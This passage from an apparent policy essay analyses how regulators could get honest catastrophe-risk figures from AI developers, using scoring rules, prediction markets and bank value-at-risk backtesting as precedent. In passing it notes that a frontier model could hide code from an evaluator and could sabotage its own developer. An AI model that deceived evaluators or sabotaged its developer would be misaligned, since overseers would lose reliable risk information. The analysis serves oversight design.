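r = p − G/(2K),

or zero if that figure is negative. The understatement, G/(2K), is the same number of percentage points whatever the true risk. It therefore distorts small risks the most in proportion, and those are the ones that matter for catastrophes.

If each percentage point of reported risk costs the developer $100 million, G is $10 billion. To keep the understatement to 0.1 percentage points, K must be $10 billion ÷ 0.002, or $5 trillion. If K is $250 billion or less, a developer that believes the risk is 2% will report zero.

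The logarithmic rule needs less money because it punishes a very low report so heavily when the event happens. Under that rule the best report satisfies

p − r = (G/K) × r(1 − r).

| Payment scale (K) | Best report under the quadratic rule | Best report under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0% | 0.18% |
| $10 billion | 0% | 1.0% |
| $250 billion | 0% | 1.9% |
| $5 trillion | 1.9% | 2.0% |

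*(True belief 2%; each reported percentage point costs $100 million.)*

The logarithmic rule needs a K of about $186 billion to get this developer to report 1.9%. If the event then happened, the developer would owe about $740 billion. The regulator could add a fixed sum to every payment so that the developer never owed anything, but it would then have to provide that money itself.

Suppose a regulator's tripwire blocks a release worth $1 billion to the developer whenever the reported risk reaches 10%. A developer that believes the risk is 12% can report just under 10% and lose only 0.02² = 0.0004 of K in expected score. Deterring that lie takes a K of more than $2.5 trillion. A developer that believes the risk is 30% would have to understate it by 20 points, and a K of $25 billion would deter that. Payment for accuracy is therefore much better at preventing large lies than small ones near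 the threshold.

A developer with a good record on validation events still has a stake in the risk figure it reports. It can forecast its release dates honestly, since nobody will halt its work because of a release date, and then use its reputation to support a false figure for biological risk. The regulator could bring G down to zero by ignoring the developer's figure when it decides what to allow, but then it would be paying for a forecast it couldn't use. Abaluck's design avoids this by basing the consequences on the evaluators' figures.

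### Causing, preventing and hiding the event

A developer that has forecast a low risk of theft earns as much by hiding a theft as by preventing one, and the gain can be large. Under the quadratic rule, the difference between a year with no recorded theft and a year with one is

K(1 − r²) − K[1 − (1 − r)²] = K(1 − 2r).

With a K of $100 million and a forecast of 20%, a developer gains $60 million by concealing a theft. If audits uncover one concealed theft in four, and the regulator then corrects the score, the fine must exceed $180 million to make concealment unprofitable. Raising K to discourage false forecasts also increases the gain from concealment. At the $5 trillion needed to overcome the outside stake, a developer that had reported 1.9% would gain about $4.8 trillion by hiding a single theft.

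Abaluck treats concealment as the main way labs would resist, and proposes regular audits of the information that evaluators receive, large civil penalties, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. Abaluck concedes that nobody can entirely prevent a frontier model from hiding code from an evaluator, and suggests that evaluators allow for this in their forecasts. A developer under direct scoring would need the same policing. Otherwise the regulator would depend on the developer to report the thefts that lower its pay.

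Some of Abaluck's validation events suit evaluators but not developers, because developers can control the outcomes. A developer that forecasts a release by June with 99% confidence can release the model by then. It can also hold back work on a benchmark to make its forecast come true. Its record would then look excellent without being evidence that it forecasts well.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

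A forecast can also affect an event through the regulator's response. If the evaluators forecast a disaster, and the regulator then halts the release and nothing happens, the forecast will look like a false alarm. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that sometimes no correct forecast exists. In its simplified Covid example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because an outbreak follows any forecast of 50% or less, and distancing prevents one after any higher forecast.

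Conditional forecasts solve this part of the problem. A forecaster can correctly say that there will be an outbreak if people don't distance and no outbreak if they do, because officials' choices don't make either statement false. Abaluck's forecasts are also conditional, giving the probability of disaster if the developer releases the model.

However, the regulator can check only the forecast for the option it chose, so the forecaster has a new way to gain from a false report. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a decision-maker has two options, with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and picks the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first option and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If the forecaster instead rates the first option at 20%, the decision-maker picks the second and nobody tests the false forecast. The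 expected score rises to about 0.81 because the second option is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts in general when forecasts influence decisions like this.

In AI regulation, the untested forecasts would mostly be the ones that predicted high risk. If an evaluator's forecast triggered a pause, the release would not happen and the forecast would never be tested. The record would therefore cover only releases that the evaluators had rated fairly safe. An evaluator that constantly raised false alarms could keep a good score, because those alarms would not be counted.

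One remedy is for the regulator to decide at random occasionally and give extra weight to the scores from unlikely decisions. If it let one in twenty flagged releases go ahead, it would multiply the scores for those releases by twenty. This is reasonable for minor software faults, but no regulator should allow the release of a model it thinks might cause a pandemic in order to grade a forecast. Another remedy is to pay the forecaster a share of what the decision-maker gains from the decision. This rewards useful advice only if the forecaster has no larger stake of its own.

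### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (2011) open *Calibration* by asking whether a forecaster who gave a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it then rained. A single day is not enough to tell, so a calibration test needs a long record of forecasts. Abaluck's validation events are meant to provide that record, but a forecaster can pass a calibration test with very little knowledge.

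Suppose the chance of a security incident is 5% in half of all quarters and 35% in the other half, in no obvious order. A well-informed forecaster reports the correct figure each quarter, while an ignorant one always reports the average, 20%. Both are calibrated, so both would pass a pass-or-fail test of calibration, but the informed forecaster would earn a better quadratic score on average.

That trick works only if the average is stable, but in 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives events can pass the calibration test on any sequence of outcomes, as long as the forecasts can be chosen at random. Roughly, the forecaster tracks which past figures have turned out too high or too low, then picks at random between neighbouring figures so that the errors cancel.

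*Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the problem to many other tests that seldom reject a correct forecaster. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but Olszewski and Sandroni show that any such test must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. A regulator would have to ask what the developer would forecast next quarter if a theft happened this quarter, and what it would forecast if none did. This is fairly practical with an AI evaluator, since a tester can run it on invented histories. A company's risk committee would find it much harder to file a forecast for every possible future.

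These theorems concern very long records. With a short record, a dishonest developer can seem accurate by luck. If it reports a 0.1% chance of theft in each of twenty quarters when the true chance is 5% per quarter, there is a 36% probability that no theft happens and its forecasts look accurate.

A developer that knows the true risk can also use that knowledge to mislead the regulator. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) works out how far an expert who knows the true probabilities can distort its forecasts and still pass a calibration test. The expert can give the same forecast on occasions with different true probabilities, as long as the forecast equals their average. In the example above, if the regulator steps in at 30%, the informed developer can report 20% every quarter. It stays perfectly calibrated and the regulator never steps in, even in quarters when the risk is 35%.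 The developer can't pass the test by reporting 5% every quarter, because incidents would then happen four times as often as forecast.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions with a proper scoring rule is the best protection against evaluators that always report the average, because they will score worse than evaluators that can tell quiet quarters from dangerous ones. Abaluck's requirement that evaluators outperform superforecasters or markets calls for this comparison, and it is more useful than requiring calibration.

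### Forecasts given as ranges

A careful developer might not believe any single figure and might instead say that the evidence supports a risk of anywhere from 1% to 10%. A regulator would want to know about that uncertainty. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no fixed scoring rule can strictly reward an honest range.

Suppose one developer believes the risk is exactly 5% and another believes only that it is between 1% and 10%. For the first to be honest, reporting "5%" must pay at least as well as reporting the range when the true probability is 5%. For the second to be honest, reporting the range must pay at least as well as any other report at every probability inside it, including 5%. So at 5% the two reports must pay the same on average. The same argument applies to every figure and every range that contains it, including 0 to 100%.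 The only rules that meet all these conditions pay the same amount for every report, so they give developers no reason to be honest.

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by adding chance. The regulator announces that it will turn the range into a single figure by giving its ends random weights, drawn after the developer reports. It then acts on that figure and pays the developer a share of the benefit from the decision. Because the developer does not know how much each end will count, it does best by reporting both truthfully. This works for a developer that cares only about the payment, but one with an outside stake would still shift the whole range downwards. If the regulator accepted only single figures, a developer sincerely unsure between 1% and 10% could report 1% without stating anything it believed to be false.

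### The probability that no precursor tests

Even a perfectly honest forecast of a precursor covers only part of the risk. For a catastrophe that begins with a theft of model weights,

P(catastrophe) = P(theft) × P(catastrophe if there is a theft).

Scoring the theft forecast tests only the estimated chance of theft, not the estimated chance that a theft would lead to catastrophe. Two developers who both put the chance of theft this year at 20% would get the same score, even if one thinks a theft would lead to catastrophe 5% of the time and the other 0.05%.

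| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if there is a theft | 5% | 0.05% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.01% |
| Quadratic score if there is no theft | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Quadratic score if there is a theft | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100, but they always receive the same score. A developer that wants a low overall figure can forecast thefts honestly, collect the full reward for accuracy and understate only the second factor.

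A regulator could also try to score the second factor, by checking whether each theft led to a catastrophe. But a developer that believed 5% and reported 0.05% would lose an expected 0.25% or so of the payment, and only in the one year in five with a theft. On a full payment of $1 million, that averages about $490 a year. The record would also be slow to expose the lie. Each theft that caused no catastrophe would favour the lower figure by a ratio of only 0.9995 to 0.95, so the combined ratio would take about 59 such thefts to reach 20 to 1, or nearly 300 years at one theft every five years.

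Adding intermediate events helps a little. The regulator could ask whether a thief would get the model running, then attempt an attack with it, then kill 50 people. Each event is closer to the catastrophe than the one before, but also rarer. If the theft has a 20% chance each year, and each later event has a 20% chance once the previous one has happened, all four happen in only about one year in 625. The probability that a serious attack leads to a catastrophe remains untested unless the catastrophe happens. The regulator could get that probability from independent experts, so that at least the developer wouldn't set it.

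The formula also omits any catastrophe that doesn't begin with a theft. A model could sabotage its own developer without first being stolen, and a perfect record of forecasting thefts would provide no evidence about that risk.

### Near-term accuracy and views on extinction

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions had no significant correlation with their estimates of extinction risk. If accuracy on small events carried over to large ones, the best short-range forecasters might at least have agreed with one another about the large ones, but the tournament showed no such pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up used 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy.

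This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of experts or superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A scheme that scored forecasts of rare precursors would have the same weakness, since a developer could score well for years by predicting that nothing would happen.

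The experts in the tournament were more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But the experts may simply have expected technology of all kinds to advance faster. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting faster progress would have helped the experts on the AI benchmarks whether or not they were right about how likely a more capable AI is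 to kill people, so their accuracy there may not be a reason to give more weight to their higher estimates of extinction risk.

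## Prediction markets on AI events as an outside check

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payouts depend on future events. Its prices can give a regulator a second risk estimate that the developer doesn't write. Traders set these prices by risking their own money. No market can price human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning contract, but traders can bet on survivable events such as thefts, accidents and attacks.

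### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance expects to gain on average by buying below 5 cents or selling above it. Selling amounts to buying the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen and costs 92 cents when "yes" trades at 8. Traders who disagree with the price push it towards their own beliefs, so it reflects a rough average of opinion, weighted by money. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, accepts in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that the prices carry information about an event's probability.

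A regulator could ask an exchange to list a contract that copies the developer's definition of a catastrophe. If the developer reports a 0.5% risk and the contract trades at 8 cents on the dollar for a month, the developer would have to explain the gap in writing. It might have a good explanation, such as test results that traders haven't seen. The regulator could require this explanation without assuming that the price is accurate.

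### How large the gap has to be

Suppose the developer reports a 0.5% risk for the next twelve months, and traders can buy "yes" at 4 cents or sell it at 2. The midpoint, 3%, is six times the developer's figure, but a trader who believes the developer can't profit from the difference. To sell at 2 cents, she pays 98 cents for a "no" contract, plus a fee of, say, half a cent. If she could earn 4% interest elsewhere, her 98.5 cents would grow to about 102.4 cents by the end of the year, while the contract pays at most 100. The midpoint could therefore stay at 3% even if every trader were certain that nothing would happen.

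In general, let q be the developer's figure, B the price at which traders can sell "yes", f the fee and i the interest forgone. A trader who believes the developer gains by selling only if

1 − q > (1 − B + f)(1 + i).

At q = 0.5%, B must exceed 4.8 cents, which puts the midpoint above 5.8%. The table shows the results for other figures, and for an exchange that pays the full 4% on money held in contracts.

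| Developer's figure | Lowest midpoint that contradicts it, no interest paid | Lowest midpoint that contradicts it, interest paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 11.5% |

*(One-year contract, half-cent fee, two-cent difference between buying and selling prices.)*

If a developer reports a 10% risk, the market price has to be one and a half times that figure before it is much evidence that the report is too low. If the developer reports 0.5%, the price has to be almost twelve times as high. Most of this gap comes from interest, because a trader who bets against an unlikely event ties up nearly a dollar for each dollar of payout and earns no interest on it in the meantime.

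Even a gap of the right size may only show that nobody has bothered to trade. Suppose a trader can sell contracts at 8 cents, but buyers want only 10,000 of them. A trader who puts the probability at 0.5% would tie up $9,250 for a year and expect to gain $330, which is too little to justify studying a laboratory's security. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) makes the same point about professional traders, who would rather have a 1% edge in a billion-dollar market than a 10% edge in a $50 million one.

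A low price isn't very reassuring either. If "yes" costs 2 cents, fees and interest make buying it worthwhile only for traders who put the risk above 2.6%.

If the developer's figure is for the risk after it releases a model, the matching contract would be conditional, with everyone getting their money back if the model stays unreleased. This creates a further problem, because the prices of such contracts can mislead, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains using elections. Suppose safety tests have a 75% chance of going well. If they go well, the developer has a 90% chance of releasing the model, and the risk after release is 1%. If they go badly, it has a 10% chance of releasing the model, and the risk after release is 9%. The contract should trade at about 1.3%, because most releases would follow good tests. But if the developer released the model whatever the tests found, the risk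 would be 3%.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a second market on what the conditional price will be just before the decision. By then traders would know the developer's test results and the conditional price would be either 1% or 9%, so the second market should trade at the probability-weighted average, 3%. This works only if the developer has published the results by that date.

### What people were betting on in 2026

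The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency and operated offshore for years. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of both by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus. Sports made up about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's. A few dozen contracts tracked AI, and traders put about $25 million into those on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version uses Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The analysis mentions no AI contract on a safety incident and concludes that the existing AI contracts are too poor to help anyone make a decision.

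Asterisk counted 2,821 prediction-market contracts on risks such as wars, measles outbreaks and bank failures, with $3.8 billion traded. But these markets attracted enough traders only when a story was already big, so they tracked known dangers and did not reveal new ones. This seriously limits their use to a regulator worried about a danger only the developer has seen.

### A proposal to pay for better markets

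In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Empiricrafting), Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose that AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropic donors pay for public markets on AI's effects, mainly on the economy. They suggest contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and on AI benchmarks. They do not propose private markets among the laboratories' staff.

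Few people will trade in a new market until others do. A funder can seed the market by offering to trade on both sides, but risks losing money to better-informed traders. In *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, Fradkin and Karger prefer sponsorship, in which the funder pays traders to post offers that bring buying and selling prices closer together. Nobody knows how much money this would take, so they ask for $250,000 to find out over four months. They estimate that the full scheme would cost about $10 million.

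The proposal sets four tests for a good contract, and contracts on AI safety do badly on them:

- **Anyone can check the outcome.** The proposal rejects questions about what AI "caused", yet a regulator needs to know whether an attack would have failed without the model.
- **The source of data is stable.** The proposal rules out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure, which describes most thefts of model weights.
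- **No trader can move the outcome.** A developer can prevent, cause or hide many of the events in question.
- **People care enough to trade.** A contract on a deadly attack might pass, but one on a laboratory's internal controls probably wouldn't.

According to the proposal, hedging can also bias a price. An insurer might pay 5 cents for a contract on a 3% risk because the money would arrive when the insurer most needed it. Traders who expected money to buy less after a disaster would push the price down.

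### How accurate prices are for rare and distant events

The best-known evidence for long-range markets comes from elections. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a study in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, beat opinion polls in the large majority of comparisons made more than 100 days ahead. But accuracy on close elections may not carry over to events with a 1% chance of happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says prediction platforms are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, but markets struggle when the answer is decades away.

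Heavier trading seems to make prediction markets somewhat more accurate. In Asterisk's sample, which included 5,703 resolved contracts, those that lasted at least 90 days tended to be more accurate when they were more heavily traded. Asterisk found no significant relationship for shorter contracts. The longer contracts are the relevant ones here, but people least like to trade them. In March 2024, according to Works in Progress, gamblers had staked £5,190 on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a minor tennis match then in progress.

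Kalshi's early Covid contracts suggest caution about thinly traded markets. They averaged $8,000 in trades, and one on whether German cases would pass 35,000 was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived. Cases did pass that number. One such miss is weak evidence of mispricing, since 3% events should happen three times in a hundred. Checking whether such low prices are accurate takes a long record of outcomes, which AI incidents don't yet provide.

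### Traders with inside information

A laboratory's employees know things about its models that outside traders don't. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets can reveal this information, and considers subsidising the most important ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should only make prices more accurate.

US authorities have charged at least one employee of an AI developer, whom they accused of insider trading with company data (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). The data concerned web searches, not the safety of AI models. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a case closer to AI safety, in which a market on Manifold, a play-money site, revealed a public warning about AI before its release. Commenters disagreed about whether that counted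 as a prediction, and one urged people with semi-confidential information to think hard before trading on it.

Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies have been scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information, and Hong (2026) reports in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* that Kalshi has tightened its own policing. In 2024, Works in Progress could still write that prediction markets had no ban on insider trading, but an employee who relied on that today might end up in court.

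Insiders may not always improve a market. Outsiders who expect to lose to them may stop trading, and then the price stops moving between leaks. A sponsor can prevent this by always offering to trade and accepting the losses, in effect buying the information. The possible winnings also have to be large enough to tempt an insider. Astral Codex Ten relays an argument that the White House press secretary was unlikely to have cut a briefing short for a bet, because she could have won only about $4,000. A safety researcher who bet on their knowledge of a theft would risk losing their job and being prosecuted for a similar amount.

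Fradkin and Karger raise the possibility of barring employees of frontier AI companies from their markets. That would remove the legal problem, but it would also exclude the information a regulator most wants. A laboratory could instead run a market among its own staff and send the prices to the regulator. Google and Microsoft have tried internal markets, though all such trials were small, according to Asterisk. Staff who own shares would still lose money if a high price delayed a launch. Legal protection for staff who report dangers directly looks like a better way to get the same information.

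### Traders who want a low price

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people with stakes in AI companies may distort prices, and that thin long-range markets are especially vulnerable. The cost of distorting a price is easy to calculate in a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule. Robin Hanson, who also proposed the refuge tickets, designed this rule for a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after every purchase. In effect, each trader earns the new price's logarithmic score minus the old price's. The sponsor sets a scale, b, that determines how much money it takes to move the price.

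Suppose b is $100,000 and the contract starts at 5 cents. The sponsor can lose at most about $300,000. A developer that believes the risk really is 5% wants the regulator to see 1%. It buys "no" contracts for about $161,000, which brings the price down to 1 cent. If nothing happens it gets its money back with a profit of about $4,100, and if the event happens it loses the whole $161,000. Its expected loss is

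b × [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))],

where p is its belief and r is the new price. That comes to about $4,100. If each percentage point of apparent risk costs the developer $100 million, it gains $400 million.

Outsiders who still put the probability at 5% can push the price back up by buying, and they expect to gain what the developer lost. A developer that keeps selling therefore pays people to research its risks. But it can afford to, because repeating the trade a thousand times would cost it about $4 million on average, or 1% of what it stands to gain.

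The outsiders also have to know that 5% is right, because a large sale by the developer might mean it has good news. If the developer trades last, its most profitable price is the same as its best report under the logarithmic rule, with b replacing the payment scale K. G is again what the developer loses as the figure rises from 0 to 100%. Traders who know G can work back from the price to the developer's belief. At G = b, for example, a developer that believes 5% leaves the price at 2.5%, and one that believes 2% leaves it at 1%. The price misleads traders who don't know G, because they can't tell a biased 2.5% from an honest one. It also misleads when G is so much larger than b that every belief puts the price near zero. With G at $10 billion and b at $100,000, even a developer that believed 50% would push the price below a thousandth of a cent.

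A regulator could ban developers and their staff from trading, and average prices over several weeks. From 29 January 2027, a CFTC rule will require US exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), which should make the ban easier to enforce there. A developer that traded through friends or anonymous accounts abroad would still be hard to catch.

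Traders can also tamper with the source that settles a contract. Astral Codex Ten recounts how a respected war map briefly showed a Ukrainian town as captured, hours before a contract on its capture closed. Polymarket paid out, the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute that publishes the map fired a staff member. If an AI contract relied on a developer's own incident page, the developer could tamper with the source without outside help.

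### Contracts that reward harm

Someone planning to steal a model's weights could first buy contracts that pay out if a theft occurs. In a market with b set at $100,000 and a price of 3 cents, that person could win up to about $350,000 from the sponsor. A larger subsidy attracts more research but increases this possible gain in the same proportion.

Someone who bets that an AI disaster will happen could profit by causing it. The usual replies are that the bet leaves a trail for investigators and that exchanges can limit its size. At a contract price of 3 cents, a limit of $100 per trader would keep winnings to about $3,200, but it would also leave honest traders with little reason to do research. Another reply is that someone who wanted to profit from harming a listed company can already bet against its shares in a much larger market. This is less convincing for privately owned developers,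 and for attacks that hurt the public without hurting any particular company. Holders of "no" contracts instead have an incentive to prevent the event or keep it quiet.

### What US law allows

US law lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill.

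The CFTC approved a replacement on 4 December 2026, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. As EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) explains, the new rule doesn't automatically ban contracts on the listed activities. The agency has ten days from a contract's listing to start a review and normally has to decide within 90, and if it issues no order, trading can continue. It weighs a contract's value for hedging and information against the dangers of manipulation and misuse of confidential information. It expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. Applied to AI, the rule would probably work like this:

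| Contract | Listed activity | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Which laboratory has the best model | None | Outside the rule |
| An accidental AI failure does $1 billion of damage | Probably none | Probably outside the rule |
| Theft of model weights | Illegal activity | Open to review, with insider knowledge counting against it |
| Terrorists use a model to kill 50 people | Terrorism | Almost certainly blocked |

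The rule therefore most restricts the contracts a safety regulator would most want. State law adds more uncertainty. The Defiant's *US Event-Contract Rules* (2026) reports that the CFTC claims exclusive authority over these exchanges, but courts have split over whether state gambling laws also apply. States and the National Football League were among those urging the Supreme Court to take up sports contracts in October, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026).

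A forecasting tournament might avoid these rules, because nobody buys or sells a contract. Metaculus runs one on AI and jobs with a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of it for accuracy. A regulator could pay for a similar tournament on biological attacks. The prize pool would limit what anyone could gain from causing an attack, and a developer couldn't move the result just by spending money, though it could enter its own forecasters.

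## Bank trading-risk models checked against daily losses

A regulator can also check a firm's risk estimates against the firm's own results, as bank regulators have done since the late 1990s. Large banks estimate how much their trading could lose, and the estimate determines how much capital they must hold. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It is expensive, so a bank gains from a low estimate, much as an AI developer gains from a low reported risk. But a bank learns its trading profit or loss every trading day, so its supervisor can backtest the estimates by comparing them with the actual results.

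### The 1996 rules

The Basel Committee is a group of regulators from countries with major banking centres, whose members write its recommendations into national law. In 1996 it let banks calculate their trading capital with their own models instead of a standard formula. The industry had asked for this, according to the Committee's overview of the change. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes how supervisors should check those models.

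The models estimate value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Suppose a bank's value at risk stays at $100 million a day. The bank scales this up to ten days, usually by multiplying by the square root of 10, and then triples the result, so it must hold about $950 million in capital.

An exception is a day on which the bank loses more than its reported value at risk. Each quarter, the supervisor counts the exceptions over the past year, about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The count determines the bank's zone and the multiplier used to set its capital requirement.

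| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can demonstrate that its model is sound, for instance by showing that sudden market turmoil caused the exceptions. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic. The supervisor can forbid the bank to use a model that has severe faults.

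### What the test catches, and what lying saves

An honest bank with an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year by bad luck alone. A bank whose true exception rate is 2% instead of 1% has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee accepted that no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also flagging many good ones, so it created a yellow zone where supervisors use judgement.

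The next table converts these exception rates into understatements of value at risk, assuming trading results follow a bell curve. It also gives the average capital each bank would hold in the long run, as a multiple of its true value at risk.

| Understatement of value at risk | True rate of exceptions | Chance of staying green | Chance of red | Average multiplier | Capital held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
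| None | 1% | 89.2% | 0.03% | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 12% | 2% | 43.9% | 3.0% | 3.32 | 2.93 |
| 19% | 3% | 12.8% | 22% | 3.63 | 2.94 |
| 25% | 4% | 2.7% | 55% | 3.84 | 2.89 |
| 29% | 5% | 0.5% | 81% | 3.94 | 2.79 |

The multiplier alone doesn't make honest reporting more profitable than understating risk. The committee chose the increases to bring the capital required under a faulty model back up to the proper level, not to punish the bank, so a bank that gets caught ends up holding roughly what it should have held anyway. Because some banks aren't caught, a bank that understates its risk holds less capital on average, even after the penalties.

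The saving is small for modest lies, but the multiplier stops at four. A bank that reported half its true value at risk would be in the red zone almost permanently, yet would hold only twice its true value at risk, about a third less than an honest bank. What deters such a bank is the prospect of an investigation and the loss of its model. (A rival proposal from the 1990s, the pre-commitment approach, would have penalised a bank for losing more than a maximum it had named itself.)

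The penalty also comes late. A bank with a clean record that begins understating its value at risk by 19% will have an exception on about 3% of days, so it will take about 167 trading days, or eight months, to reach the five exceptions that trigger the penalty.

### Banks that overstated their risk

Early studies found that banks instead overstated their risk. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceptions in 3,640 daily results, when accurate models would have produced about 36. At four of the banks, average value at risk was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days. The six largest Canadian banks were even more cautious. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found two exceptions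 in 7,354 trading days, when 74 were expected, and estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

These banks held more capital than the rules required, partly for accounting reasons. Banks' daily results include fees from customers, but their value at risk leaves fees out. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit as a rough correction, the average rate of exceptions rose to about 1%. Some banks also added up the risks of separate trading desks as though all the desks would have their worst day together.

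Neither explanation fully accounts for the three most cautious banks, whose exception rates barely changed after the correction. They had less experience of modelling and generally used simpler models. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest that such banks overstated their risk because supervisors test only for too many exceptions. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, also blames these one-sided penalties. A regulator gains some safety from an overstated figure, but learns less about the bank's actual risk.

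Fees can also hide a bad model. If a bank with a value at risk of $100 million loses $110 million on its positions but earns $20 million in fees, it records a loss of $90 million and no exception. The Basel Committee noticed this problem in 1996 and urged banks to develop the ability to run a second test, based on the profit or loss they would have had if their positions had not changed overnight. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson later found in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* that most banks still tested their models on results that included fees and trading during the day, which could let faulty models pass.

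Berkowitz and O'Brien also tested a simple formula that used only each bank's past daily results. Its estimates were lower on average than those of the banks' models, losses exceeded its estimates on about 1% of days, and it adapted faster when markets became volatile. The banks' models forecast no better than the formula, even though the banks knew every position they held.

### Banks that understated it when capital was short

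A bank with capital to spare can afford to overstate its risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines what happens when banks lack spare capital, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
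|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The financial crisis explains much of the jump, since markets became more volatile than any model had predicted. To separate bad luck from misreporting, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. A bank whose equity (shareholders' capital relative to assets) fell by one standard deviation had, on average, 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. A bank that had only taken bigger risks should have reported a higher value at risk and had no change in its exceptions.

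Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its value at risk by about 20%. The bell-curve arithmetic above gives a similar figure, because 1.17 extra exceptions in a quarter would raise the exception rate to nearly 3%.

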